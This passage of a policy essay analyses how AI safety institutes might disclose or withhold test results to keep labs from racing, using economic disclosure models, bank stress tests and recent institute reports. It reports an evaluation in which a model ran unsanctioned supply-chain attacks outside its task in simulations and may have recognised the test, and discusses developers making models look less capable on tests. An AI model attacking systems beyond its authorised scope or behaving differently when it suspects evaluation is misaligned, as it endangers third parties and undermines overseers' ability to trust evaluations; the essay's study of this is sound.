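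The rumour was also inaccurate. OpenAI later learned that the mathematicians behind it, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had at that point solved a version of the Euler problem. A false or exaggerated report of progress can therefore start a large research effort. Buckmaster told Scientific American that OpenAI apparently already had a team on Navier–Stokes, and alleged that it changed its approach after learning about his work. OpenAI says it did not see any of that work before its release.

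If OpenAI already had a team, the rumour may only have changed the direction of its research. Without a record of its earlier plans, outsiders can't tell how much sooner it acted because of the rumour. The episode also includes no safety warning and no evidence that OpenAI cut safety work. The company says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation.

The effect on future disclosure may last longer. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warned that researchers may now have reason to stop sharing promising directions, because even a rumour can trigger "a massive amount of AI-powered effort". Labs have the same fear when an institute asks them for early results.

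### When a lab wants its rivals to know

Some labs will volunteer good news about their progress to discourage competitors. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) studies two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm can prove that it has made the first breakthrough without revealing how.

The effect on a rival depends on how far the rival has progressed. The effort levels below come from solving the paper's equations for a race with public progress, no discounting, and a prize and cost parameter both equal to 1.

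| Firm's own progress | Effort if rival has no breakthrough | Effort if rival has one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| One breakthrough | 0.38 | 0.67 |

A firm still at the start works about 30% less when it learns that its rival has moved ahead. A firm that has already made a breakthrough works much harder when it learns that its rival is level with it. Announcing progress also puts a firm at a disadvantage, because its rival will then keep its own progress secret.

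Firms that can choose whether to reveal a breakthrough do so immediately only if research is slow and difficult, because the rival is then likely to remain at the start for a long time. If research is easy, neither firm ever announces a breakthrough. At intermediate levels of difficulty, each firm wants to discourage the other but prefers that the other reveal first. Ding cites a 2026 paper by Kocourek and Eugen Kováč that identifies when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing.

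These two theories imply opposite biases in an institute's data. If rivals can still catch up, the labs that report tend to be less advanced than those that stay silent. If news of a lead makes rivals give up, the advanced labs report and the others don't. An institute that estimated the capability gap from voluntary announcements could therefore underestimate it in the first case and overestimate it in the second.

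*Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that news of a competitor's interim success in a drug trial may deter or encourage a company's own research, depending on how strong the competitor is. It finds evidence of deterrence in data on individual drug projects.

Technical disclosures differ because they help the rival as well as inform it. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) finds that a leading firm may still disclose, to show its commitment to a project and persuade its rival to leave. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018), firms don't know whether the first stage of a project is possible. A firm that solves it early discloses the solution to secure its reward, while one that solves it later keeps quiet, hoping its rival will soon conclude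 the stage is impossible and quit.

Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that excessive rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing intermediate breakthroughs. If labs think winning the AI race will bring enormous rewards, an institute should expect few voluntary disclosures of technical progress.

Even a successful deterrent announcement may not serve a regulator's purpose. In Kocourek's model, the announcement reduces the rival's research effort, but in the earlier race models, a developer that is behind keeps racing and cuts safety work instead. The institute would have to check whether the rival cuts research or safety work.

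### Pay labs in information

An institute without legal powers has to make cooperation worthwhile for labs, and information may be all it can offer them. The best designs from the earlier sections are therefore harder to use, because they give labs as little useful information as possible.

In the invented one-lab example, the pass mark of 20 leaves Lab A no better off than if the institute said nothing. If the institute told A whether it had passed only in exchange for A's own test results, and handing them over lowered A's payoff by 0.10, A would refuse. To get the results, the institute must raise the pass mark to 30, which raises A's expected gain from 0.20 to 0.30 and the chance of rushing from 20% to 30%. No other signal can secure A's cooperation with less rushing, because A can gain only from more rushing when the gap is narrow.

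The institute may also need private facts that it can't check. It then faces a *truth-telling constraint*, which requires that a lab do at least as well by reporting honestly and following the advice as by lying and then doing whatever suits it. The institute has to rule out lying and ignoring the advice in combination, because a lab may plan to do both.

In the earlier version where A hears a rumour, the institute could cut rushing from 43% to 30% if it knew which rumour A had heard, so it has a strong reason to ask. But A has a reason to lie if it has heard that the gap is wide. If it tells the truth, the institute's best policy is to say nothing, so A stays careful and gains nothing. If it claims to have heard that the gap is narrow, it receives a signal that sometimes proves the gap is narrow, and its expected gain rises to 0.28.

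A would therefore lie. Adding truth-telling constraints to the linear program raises the minimum rushing back to 43%, so the institute gains nothing by asking. It would do better to look for a way to check the answer, for example by requiring labs to keep dated records of what they learned about rivals.

### Tests that a lab can influence

Test results can be misleading even when a developer hands them all over, because the developer can make a model look less capable by giving it poor instructions, too little time or too few tools. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study how to design a test when the party being tested can falsify what goes into it. The designer then has to consider how each possible test would change that party's behaviour, because the test that is most informative about honest developers may also be the most tempting to manipulate.

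In an invented example, the institute issues a danger notice for any model that scores 50 or more. A notice reduces the lab's payoff by 10, and each point the lab takes off its measured score reduces it by 1. Every lab with a true score between 50 and 60 will therefore lower its result to avoid the notice. If the institute moves the threshold to 40, it will issue notices for all the models that truly score above 50, but labs with true scores between 40 and 50 will lower their results, so the recorded scores will still be wrong.

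The institute could instead issue five grades of notice, 10 points apart, each raising the lab's loss by 2. A lab would lower its score by at most 2 points to avoid the next grade up. Several small steps give a lab less reason to manipulate the test than one large step, but they also reveal more to anyone who sees the grades. The institute can also make manipulation harder, for example by running its own tests or checking a sample of the lab's original records.

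### Voluntary or compulsory reporting

Compulsory reporting appears to stop developers from withholding results, but its effect depends heavily on who sees the reports. The table extends Ding's example, using a return of 4 for public warnings and 3.75 for confidential reports. Ding gives the changes in risk for the first two regimes, and the rest follow from the same values. Every row assumes that labs test as much as before.

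| Reporting regime | Chance that the rival accelerates after A finds a hazard | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, public only | 13% | −0.024 |
| Voluntary, public or confidential | 2% | −0.159 |
| Voluntary, confidential only | 0% | −0.125 |
| Compulsory, public | 100% | +0.20 |
| Compulsory, confidential | 0% | −0.40 |
| Voluntary warnings, with public certificates for clean results | 100% | +0.60 |

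Compulsory publication raises the risk because rivals can no longer doubt a lab's progress on the grounds that reporting is selective. Every lab with a hazard must report it, so a report implies a 70% chance that the lab is advanced, and the rival always accelerates. If the reports go only to the institute and defenders, the rival learns nothing from them, and compulsory reporting produces the safest result in the table.

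The last row shows that unravelling can be dangerous. Without certificates, at a return of 4, the absence of a warning lowers the chance that A has found a hazard only slightly, from 20% to 16.5%. If the institute let labs with clean results prove it publicly at no cost, they would all do so, and everyone would know that a lab without a certificate had found a hazard. Rivals would then accelerate whether or not the lab issued a warning, while defenders would still receive details from only a third of the labs with a hazard.

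The case for compulsory confidential reporting weakens if labs can choose whether to test. Suppose that A has this choice in Ding's example and must report any hazard it finds. Reporting a hazard lowers its payoff by 6 on average. Under compulsory publication, an advanced lab that finds a hazard gains 4 but loses this 6 and another 3 from its rival's response, for an average net loss of 5. Under compulsory confidential reporting, it still loses 2.25 on average. It gains nothing from a clean result, so it would rather not test under either rule.

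Voluntary reporting avoids this problem because a lab can test and then stay silent if reporting would cost too much. The institute can also avoid the problem by paying the reporting costs. A lab then gains 3.75 from finding a hazard and reporting it confidentially, or 0.5 if there is no outside reward, so it has some reason to look for one.

An institute with legal powers could require tests at fixed points in development, but a lab that would rather find nothing may run them badly, so the institute would have to specify the tests in detail or run them itself. Ding recommends pairing voluntary public warnings with compulsory confidential logs of evaluations, held by an oversight body or outside evaluator. Comparing the warnings with the logs would show which findings labs choose not to publish. A sudden fall in the number of logged tests would suggest that the duty to report was discouraging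 labs from testing.

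## Make the disclosure rule credible

An institute with reliable results still has to follow the rule it announced before seeing them. In the one-lab example, where Lab A starts with a 60% belief that the gap is narrow and rushes above 50%, the best rule reassures A in every wide case and two-thirds of the narrow ones. In the other narrow cases, the rule requires the institute to tell A that the gap is narrow. But if A trusts the rule, the institute can stop A from rushing by breaking the rule and reassuring A instead.

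The temptation is the same every time, so an institute that can change its mind will always send the reassuring message. A then learns nothing from it, keeps its belief at 60%, and always rushes. Different wording can't solve the problem. A's beliefs have to average 60%, so at least one message must leave A above 50% and make it rush. If another message made A less likely to rush, the institute would send that one instead, whatever the gap. A therefore rushes after every message, whereas under full publication it would rush only 60% of the time.

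Commitment need not be perfect, though. Suppose A knows that the institute follows its rule 80% of the time and otherwise says whatever suits it. The institute can compensate with a stricter rule that reassures A in only 58% of narrow cases, because its lapses bring the total up to two-thirds. This works as long as the institute follows its rule at least a third of the time. With the safer pass mark of 33, it must do so at least 56% of the time.

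A may also not believe the institute, and then it ignores the messages and always rushes. The pass mark of 20 therefore beats full publication only if the chance that A believes the rule is above 50%, and the pass mark of 33 only if that chance is above 60%.

### Fix the rule in law

A legislature could write the rule into a statute, but the statute may leave the regulator some discretion. According to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, when Congress made stress tests compulsory for American banks, it required the Federal Reserve to disclose the results but let regulators decide how much detail to give. An AI institute with that freedom could look at the lead first and then choose the most flattering true statement, so a suspicious lab would read "at least 35 points" as "exactly 35".

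A fixed pass mark in the statute would remove this freedom, but the best pass mark changes with what labs believe. A more practical law would let the institute revise the mark only before a round of tests begins. A pass mark is also better than a rule that reassures labs at random, because an auditor can check a single decision against the score. To check a random rule, the auditor would have to watch the draw.

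### Count the messages

Outsiders may be able to see how often an institute issues each message but not the scores behind it. For this setting, *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) defines a disclosure policy as credible if the sender cannot gain by changing which cases get which message while keeping the total for each message the same.

They compare a used-car dealer with a school. In both cases, 30% of the cars or students are good, and the buyer or employer needs to be at least 50% sure of getting a good one. If the dealer and the school could fully commit to a grading rule, both would use the prosecutor's rule and pass 60% of cases, made up of every good one and an equal number of bad ones. But the dealer values an unsold good car more than an unsold bad one, so she gains by failing the good cars and passing an equal number of bad ones. Her sales stay the same and she keeps better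 cars in stock. Buyers foresee this, so they ignore her grades. The school would rather place its able students, so the same swap would hurt it and its grades remain credible.

An AI institute could be in either position. The pass mark of 20 passes A in 80 of 100 cases. If rushing does the same harm whatever the gap, the institute gains nothing from a swap, and Lin and Liu prove that every policy is credible when that is true. But rushing may do more harm when the gap is narrow, perhaps because it provokes a rival that is close enough to respond. The institute would then prefer to pass all 60 narrow cases and only 20 of the 40 wide ones. There would still be 80 passes and 20 failures, but a pass would now mean a 75% chance of a narrow gap. A would expect this and ignore the messages.

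If rushing does more harm when the gap is wide, the institute is like the school. This could be the case if only the winner's system can cause a disaster, because a leader with a wide lead is almost certain to win. An institute therefore has to work out whether it fears rushing more when the gap is wide or when it is narrow before it relies on counts.

Detecting cheating by counting passes also takes many reports. An honest institute with a pass rate of 80% has a 10.7% chance of issuing ten passes in a row, so ten passes are weak evidence of cheating. That chance falls below 5% only at 14 in a row, which takes three and a half years of quarterly reports. These figures assume that the gap in each report is independent of the others. In practice, a lab with a wide lead this quarter will probably have one next quarter, so an honest institute could easily issue a long run of passes.

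The institute could promise a fixed quota instead, but having few reports causes problems here too. If it promised exactly four passes in every five reports, it would occasionally have to fail a lab with a wide lead. A pass would then leave A's belief at 50.3%, just high enough to make it rush. Cutting the quota to three passes in five would restore A's trust but raise rushing to 40%.

### Build a reputation

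An institute that expects to issue many reports has a reason to protect its reputation. In the one-lab example, a false pass prevents one instance of rushing. If A finds out and ignores every later report, rushing rises from 20% to 100%, which adds an average of 0.8 instances per future report. If A discovers every false pass, the institute does better by being honest as long as it expects to issue at least 1.25 more reports. If A discovers only one in ten, the threshold rises to 12.5 reports.

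Reputation is weakest near the end of a race, when few reports remain and falsely reporting a pass may be most tempting. Better detection of false reports helps at any stage. Lin and Liu mention work by Best and Quigley on how coarse feedback about past states can substitute for commitment. This suggests that an institute might not have to reveal every old score exactly.

### Prove the message is true

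Promises matter less if the institute can't lie. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) study a sender who can prove any true statement about what she knows, however vague, but can't commit in advance to what she will reveal. They show that, under three conditions, for any signal a committed sender could have chosen, there is an equilibrium without commitment that gives sender and receiver almost exactly the same average payoffs.

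The first condition is that the sender never gains from proving everything. This holds for a buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much she values a product, because full proof would lead him to charge her exactly that much. The second is that when the receiver distrusts a statement, he can always assume a worst case that no sender who could truthfully make the statement would want him to assume. The third, a smoothness condition, is that slight changes in the receiver's belief can settle his choice close to the intended one. The theorem also requires the sender's information to be spread over many possibilities, none of them very likely. With only two kinds of buyer, the best signal would group some high-value buyers with low-value ones so that those high-value buyers get a lower price. Without commitment, every high-value buyer would join that group, and the seller would raise the price.

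An institute that wants to calm Lab A breaks the first condition, because it would want to prove that the lead is large. The pass mark of 20 can still work without commitment if the lead is finely measured. Suppose the institute proves that the lead is at least 20 points whenever it can, and A responds to any other vague statement by assuming the smallest lead that the statement allows. The institute already gets the result it wants when the lead is 20 or more, and it can't truthfully claim a lead of 20 when the lead is smaller. Rushing therefore stays at 20%.

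*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* supports this with a test for cases where the sender's payoff only rises or only falls as the receiver's belief rises. The sender can do as well as she would with commitment if the best signal always leaves the receiver either certain or with a belief that gives the sender her highest possible payoff. The pass mark meets this test because a failure makes A certain that the gap is narrow and a pass keeps A careful.

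But A could also read "at least 20" as "exactly 20". The institute would then have to prove a lead of at least 60 to reassure A, and rushing would rise to 60%. Proof can therefore prevent the total collapse that cheap talk causes, but it achieves the 20% result only if A reads the statement as the institute intends.

Proof also forces full disclosure in two common situations. If the test can show only "narrow" or "wide", the institute has no true statement that covers just some of the narrow cases. And if A becomes steadily more careful as its expected lead grows, an institute that holds the best result in any band will prefer to prove it, so every band unravels. Ali and colleagues give an example in which, for this reason, the sender reveals everything even though it would be best off revealing nothing.

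Institutes could also run several tests and publish only the most flattering result. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the receiver discourages this by reacting to any unexpected disclosure in a way that leaves the sender no better off. The sender can still learn privately from extra tests.

All these results assume that proof is available. An institute's own statement about a score isn't proof, so the institute would need a second evaluator who can rerun the test or inspect the records. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of each score along with its message, as Anthropic did for unpatched flaws. A hash stops the institute from altering the score later, but it doesn't prove that the test was fair.

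### How people use the power to commit

Fréchette and colleagues also used their ball-guessing game, with 384 students in all, to compare promises with proof. The sender announced a rule linking the ball's colour to a message, then saw the ball and could secretly change the message. The receiver saw only the announced rule. The rule had a 20%, 80% or 100% chance of determining the message, depending on the group.

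In half of the groups, senders could misreport the colour, while in the others they could only report it truthfully or withhold it. Participants played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the main analysis used the last ten. The table shows how much information senders conveyed, measured as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of a perfectly rational receiver. A value of 1 means full disclosure and 0 means none.

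| What the sender can do | Result | Rule binds 20% of the time | Rule binds 80% of the time | Rule always binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreport | Theory | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Misreport | Observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Only withhold | Theory | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Only withhold | Observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

As the theory predicts, commitment leads senders who can lie to reveal more information, and senders who can withhold information but not lie to reveal less. But the observed increase was only 68% of the predicted one, and the observed decrease only 26%.

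The students also gave in to the temptation an institute would face. When they could misreport and the rule bound them 80% of the time, their announced rules scored 0.43, but the messages they chose after seeing the ball scored only 0.02. Receivers anticipated this, responding strongly to a rule that always bound the sender and largely ignoring one that did so 20% of the time.

About 30% of the strategies in that group, and 33% of those in the matching group that could only withhold, showed what Fréchette and colleagues call *commitment blindness*. These senders announced the rule they would have followed without commitment, so they revealed almost nothing if they could lie and almost everything if they could only withhold. A statistical model that allowed for these differences and for random mistakes reproduced 70% to 80% of the gap in information between the two sets of rules under full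 commitment.

If an institute made the same mistakes, a ban on misreporting would push it towards full publication, while a regime based on trust would lead it to disclose too little. Disclosing too little is the worse error in the one-lab example.

### What bank stress tests add

Bank regulators have faced a similar choice for years. In Goldstein and Leitner's model, each bank suffers a loss if its capital falls below a critical level. Banks can insure each other against shocks, but only if investors think the group has enough capital on average. The regulator should say nothing in normal times, when the average is high enough. In bad times the average is too low, so silence would leave every bank uninsured.

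By the same logic as the pass mark, the regulator should then give a high score to all the strong banks and to as many weak ones as it can without pulling the group's average capital below the critical level. Suppose the critical level is 1, 50 banks have capital of 1.2 and another 50 have 0.6. The overall average is 0.9, which is too low. A group of all 50 strong banks and 25 weak ones averages exactly 1, so those 75 can insure each other while the other 25 cannot.

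The regulator has to reveal more if banks already know their own condition. A very strong bank will not join a group with a low average, so the regulator may need several groups with different averages. If the regulator also can't randomise or leave weaker banks better off than stronger ones, the best rule generally has two thresholds, and in some circumstances it is full disclosure. A leading lab that knows roughly how far ahead it is would limit an AI institute in much the same way.

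*Adversarial coordination and public information design* (Inostroza and Pavan, 2025) considers a regulator who wants to stop investors from abandoning a bank. The bank survives if enough of them put money in. Each investor has some private information, and the regulator judges each disclosure policy by the worst way investors might respond. The best policy makes all investors do the same thing without revealing why the others are doing it. Some invest because they think the bank will survive whatever happens, and others because they expect those investors to put money in. If everyone knew exactly how strong the bank was, this reasoning could fail.

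A pass or fail is enough if no announcement can change which investors are more optimistic than others. In one example where this condition fails, investors need to be slightly more than 50% sure that the bank will survive to invest in it. If the regulator passes every bank that could survive, each investor thinks there is only a 50% chance that the bank would survive without the others' support, so all of them may stay away. The regulator can save all these banks by also announcing whether the bank's condition is middling or extreme. An AI institute that fears a bad equilibrium therefore has another reason to check whether announcing only a pass is enough.

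The evidence from actual stress tests is harder to apply. According to Goldstein and Leitner, three studies show that the tests gave markets new information and moved prices. Inostroza and Pavan cite the same studies as evidence from both the United States and the European Union. A price change shows that investors learned something, but not that publication made banks safer.

The 2009 American test is especially hard to interpret, because the government also guaranteed capital to banks that could not raise it privately. Goldstein and Leitner think the main purpose of publication was probably to convince markets that this guarantee was credible. An AI institute that tells a lab its rival is close has no equivalent guarantee to offer. During the crisis, the Federal Reserve published its test results but not the names of the banks that used its special lending facilities.

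### When labs already know more

Even a fully credible designer has less influence over players who already know more. Bergemann and Morris describe this as a general rule, and the earlier example of a rumour illustrated it. In AI, players can gain such knowledge from leaks, independent evaluators and public benchmarks.

In the one-lab example, influence disappears quickly. Suppose a public benchmark indicates whether the gap is narrow or wide and is equally likely to be right in either case. The institute also sees the benchmark and chooses its best signal in response.

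| Accuracy of the benchmark | Rushing if the institute is silent | Rushing under the best signal |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 20% |
| 70% | 54% | 30% |
| 80% | 56% | 40% |
| 90% | 58% | 50% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

A benchmark that is right up to 60% of the time does not increase rushing. Above 60%, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds a percentage point of rushing. Once the benchmark is 90% accurate, the best design reduces rushing by only ten percentage points compared with publishing everything, which may not justify the effort of making a secretive rule credible. Leaks can do more damage than benchmarks of the same accuracy because, as with the rumour, the institute may not know what a lab has heard.

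Alonso and Zachariadis find that when investors have better private information, a public stress test should sometimes reveal more and sometimes less. The direction depends partly on whether investors were optimistic or pessimistic to begin with.

Independent evaluators also help an institute by making false passes easier to detect. If they raised the share of false passes detected from one in ten to one in two, the institute would need to expect only 2.5 future reports, down from 12.5, for its reputation to keep it honest. The institute would have less influence over labs, but labs would have more reason to believe it.

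### Should a public body manage beliefs?

Many people will object to the whole idea, even if it works, because a public institute would be deciding what others may know in order to control what they do. Voters, investors and legislators would hear the same vague announcements as the labs. A legislature might want emergency rules when the lead is 25 points and none when it is 90, but under a pass mark of 20 it would hear "pass" both times. The institute could also use its secrecy to hide its own mistakes.

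Publishing the rule answers part of this objection. A pass does not mislead anyone who knows the rule, and people can argue about whether the pass mark is right. But the legislature still could not tell a result of 25 from one of 90.

A regulator that is open about its rule still has to keep the test itself secret. Leitner and Williams's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* finds that banks game a test if regulators reveal the models behind it, but may avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing if the models stay secret. An easier test can solve this second problem, but some disclosure may still be best, for example if banks have a strong appetite for risk. An AI institute could publish its pass mark and keep its test questions secret, but a lab might then drop useful defensive research because it couldn't tell how the institute would score the work.

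The institute could also publish every score after a delay of, say, a year. This would expose false passes and let the public judge the institute's record. But old scores also reveal something about the present. If last year's gap correctly indicates today's 80% of the time, publishing it has the same effect as publishing a benchmark that is 80% accurate, and the lowest possible rushing doubles from 20% to 40%. A longer delay would protect the design better, but the race might be over before anyone could hold the institute to account.

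The institute could instead give the full results immediately to an overseer, such as a legislative committee or an independent inspector. The overseer could check each message against its score, which is more reliable than counting messages. But an overseer who also wants labs to stay careful has the same reason as the institute to approve a false pass. The overseer should therefore certify only that the institute followed its rule, and face a penalty for certifying falsely. Even then, each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and the public would have to trust a second body whose evidence it can't see.

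## Choose between publishing, aggregating and withholding

Governments and AI companies already publish some test results, aggregate others and withhold the rest. None of the official bodies discussed below says it makes these choices to slow a race, so judging their disclosures by their effect on rushing applies a standard they did not set for themselves.

### A frontier line without names

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025, draws on two years of test results that AISI had previously shared mainly with government and AI companies. The public version groups results by field, such as hacking or biology, and uses lines to show the best performance so far. AISI says it does not aim to compare specific models or developers, and it withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. The newest models in the report came out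 in October 2025, about two months before publication.

The UK government's factsheet on the report, *AI Security Institute* (2025), lists transparency, public understanding and responsible debate as reasons for publishing it. It also says the government hopes to build trust and draw attention to the institute's technical work.

A best-so-far line gives leaders and laggards different information. Suppose Lab A scores 70, Lab B scores 55, and each knows its own score. From a line at 70, B learns that it is exactly 15 points behind. A learns only that B is not ahead, because B could have any score up to 70. In the one-lab example, A would therefore rush just as it does when the regulator publishes nothing. If laggards rush when they are far behind, the line may also make B rush. The line works better if A stays careful until something alarms it, because A can never learn from the line that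 a rival is close.

An average hides more, as long as it covers more than two labs. If five labs average 60 and lab A scores 70, A can work out only that the other four average 57.5. On a 100-point test, its strongest rival could be anywhere from 12.5 points behind to 30 points ahead.

The Trends Report also found that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as another's. The two models were released six months apart, and AISI names neither. If labs copy their rivals' conduct, as players seemed to in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, naming the better-protected model might encourage restraint without revealing anything about the capability gap.

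### Named results for one developer

AISI published results for named models a year before its aggregate Trends Report. Its list of publications includes evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 from late 2024. Its most striking named results so far concern OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release on 3 September, disclosed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability and that its written reasoning had become harder to monitor. It also described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope.

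AISI had tested Astra before the release and published a less flattering result 25 days after it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the tests followed incidents in which AI systems had attacked real targets during cyber evaluations. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra carried out full attacks on simulated software projects outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. On the ten scenarios most likely to provoke such attacks, stating the limits more plainly reduced the attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

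The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because OpenAI used different tests and AISI had switched off the filters that block harmful cyber activity. AISI also warned that Astra may have recognised the simulation. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's summary would have had a more favourable view of Astra's conduct. Part of AISI's finding was public at launch, since Futurum Group's analyst note *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* mentioned it on 4 September.

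News of this kind reveals little about the capability gap. It could still affect a race if a competitor concluded that OpenAI had released a model before making it safe, and felt free to do the same. Such a report would be more calming if it described what the developer then fixed.

In December, AISI published a result that reveals much more about capability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted weakness. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while Sol always failed. AISI again switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, so defenders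 were one intended audience.

These results cover only OpenAI's models, although AISI expects to test other labs' models later. Competitors therefore learn how capable OpenAI is without revealing anything about themselves. In Ding's model, a finding like this can make a rival accelerate if the rival still has a chance of catching up. Publishing the results probably added little to this effect, because OpenAI had already announced that both models had reached its Critical level.

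The amount of detail published affects what competitors learn. If AISI had said only that both models solved the test, the models would have looked equal. But it also published the median time and cost of a successful run, which fell from 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Competitors can infer from these figures how fast OpenAI is improving, but omitting them would have made it harder for defenders to judge how many attackers could afford such an attack.

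### The gap in months

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) goes further and publishes an estimate of the gap itself. On 1 May 2026, it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was "about 8 months" behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

The method comes from exam scoring. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

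1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI fitted these numbers to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting each of five fields equally. V4 scored 800, and the leading American model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. Each 200 points roughly triples the odds of success, so V4 would solve about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving. CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 matched models that were only two months old.

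Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that three of the nine V4 benchmarks explain the large difference. CAISI's figures support this, with GPT-5.5 leading by 33 to 39 percentage points on those three and by no more than 7 on the other six. One of the three, a programming test called PortBench, is private to CAISI. On another, CAISI ran only some of the tasks for V4 and estimated the rest, and it scored the third differently from the public leaderboard. Brand and Lambert point to an Epoch AI index that puts the gap between open and closed models at three to seven months. Both authors think the two measures understate what models can do with better tools, but they disagree about how far ahead the closed models are.

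The gap's concentration in three tests is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Both models score at least 90% on four of the other six, which leaves little room for a gap on those tests. Developers also can't train on the answers to a private test, which is a plausible reason V4 does worse on it. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than selecting them by their results.

Outsiders have to take CAISI's word for that, and they cannot rerun PortBench. Without making the questions public, CAISI could publish a cryptographic hash of its test set before each evaluation and let a second evaluator repeat the private tests in confidence.

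The V4 evaluation doesn't state why CAISI published it. When CAISI released an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Those remarks are about national leadership and buyers' choices.

Publishing a gap of eight months should reassure American labs if they rush when a rival seems close, but it could lead Chinese labs to take more risk. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a laggard takes slightly more risk as the gap widens. If falling behind is the main cause of rushing, publication could do real harm. It would help with Chinese labs only if they decided that they could no longer win and that trying was too expensive.

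Governments react as well. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire took V4 as a sign that the American lead was holding and that export controls were working. He recalls that an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, had raised fears that China was catching up and briefly sent US share prices down. If a government keeps or tightens export controls because of a published gap, that changes what the laggard can do, and the information models leave this effect out.

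Competing estimates also weaken an official one. Suppose an American lab believes there is a 60% chance that the gap is narrow, and will rush if that chance is above 50%. Official reports are right 80% of the time, and one that finds a wide gap lowers the lab's belief to 27%. If an independent group that is right 75% of the time then reports a narrow gap, and its errors are unrelated to the official ones, the belief rises to 53% and the lab rushes. An institute that wants its estimate to discourage rushing has to settle disputes about method before it publishes.

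### Later estimates and a deadline for defenders

CAISI and UK AISI disclosed less when they jointly assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking and gives no gap in months. K3 performed "significantly below" the best American models. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, while they reached step 28.5. It did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit in any of 41 tasks, while they did so in 20 on average. The institutes called the results preliminary and based K3's overall cyber score on a single benchmark, so its margin of error was wider than for other models.

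Defenders still had reason to worry, because K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes published their report on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI released K3 and up to four days before anyone could download it. The report therefore gave defenders a short warning at a time when competitors could already try the model themselves.

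AISI published its own estimate of the gap that July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months in unpublished tests of models from 2025. AISI says the gap matters because it is the time defenders have to prepare before today's most advanced capabilities become available without safeguards.

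A security team reads a four-month gap as a deadline, but the leading labs may read it as proof that rivals are catching up, which is dangerous news in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues. AISI could inform security teams with less risk of alarming the labs by publishing only a planning deadline, such as "prepare within four months". If AISI used the same deadline for every gap of four months or more, labs would learn only a lower bound on the gap, as they do from a pass mark. Security teams would lose little, because they have to plan for the shortest plausible gap anyway.

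### What the law requires of developers

California, New York and the European Union put the duty to disclose on developers and divide the information between the public and the authorities. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The state legislature justified the confidential part by saying that prompt incident reports help authorities respond to threats to the public. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027, and Governor Kathy Hochul presented it as building on California's framework to create a common benchmark. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

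| Rule | What the public sees | What the authorities see | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developers' safety frameworks, and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Serious incidents, and summaries of risks from models in internal use | Public reports at release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; internal risks every three months by default |
| RAISE Act | Large developers' safety frameworks | Safety incidents | Incidents within 72 hours |
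| EU code of practice | Summaries, where assessing or reducing systemic risk requires them | Full safety frameworks and model reports | Model reports normally by the time of release |

The public documents probably do little to change beliefs about the gap, because they come out with the model, when competitors can test it themselves. Competitors learn nothing from the confidential documents unless someone leaks them. In the extension of Ding's example, compulsory confidential reporting was the safest regime as long as labs kept testing.

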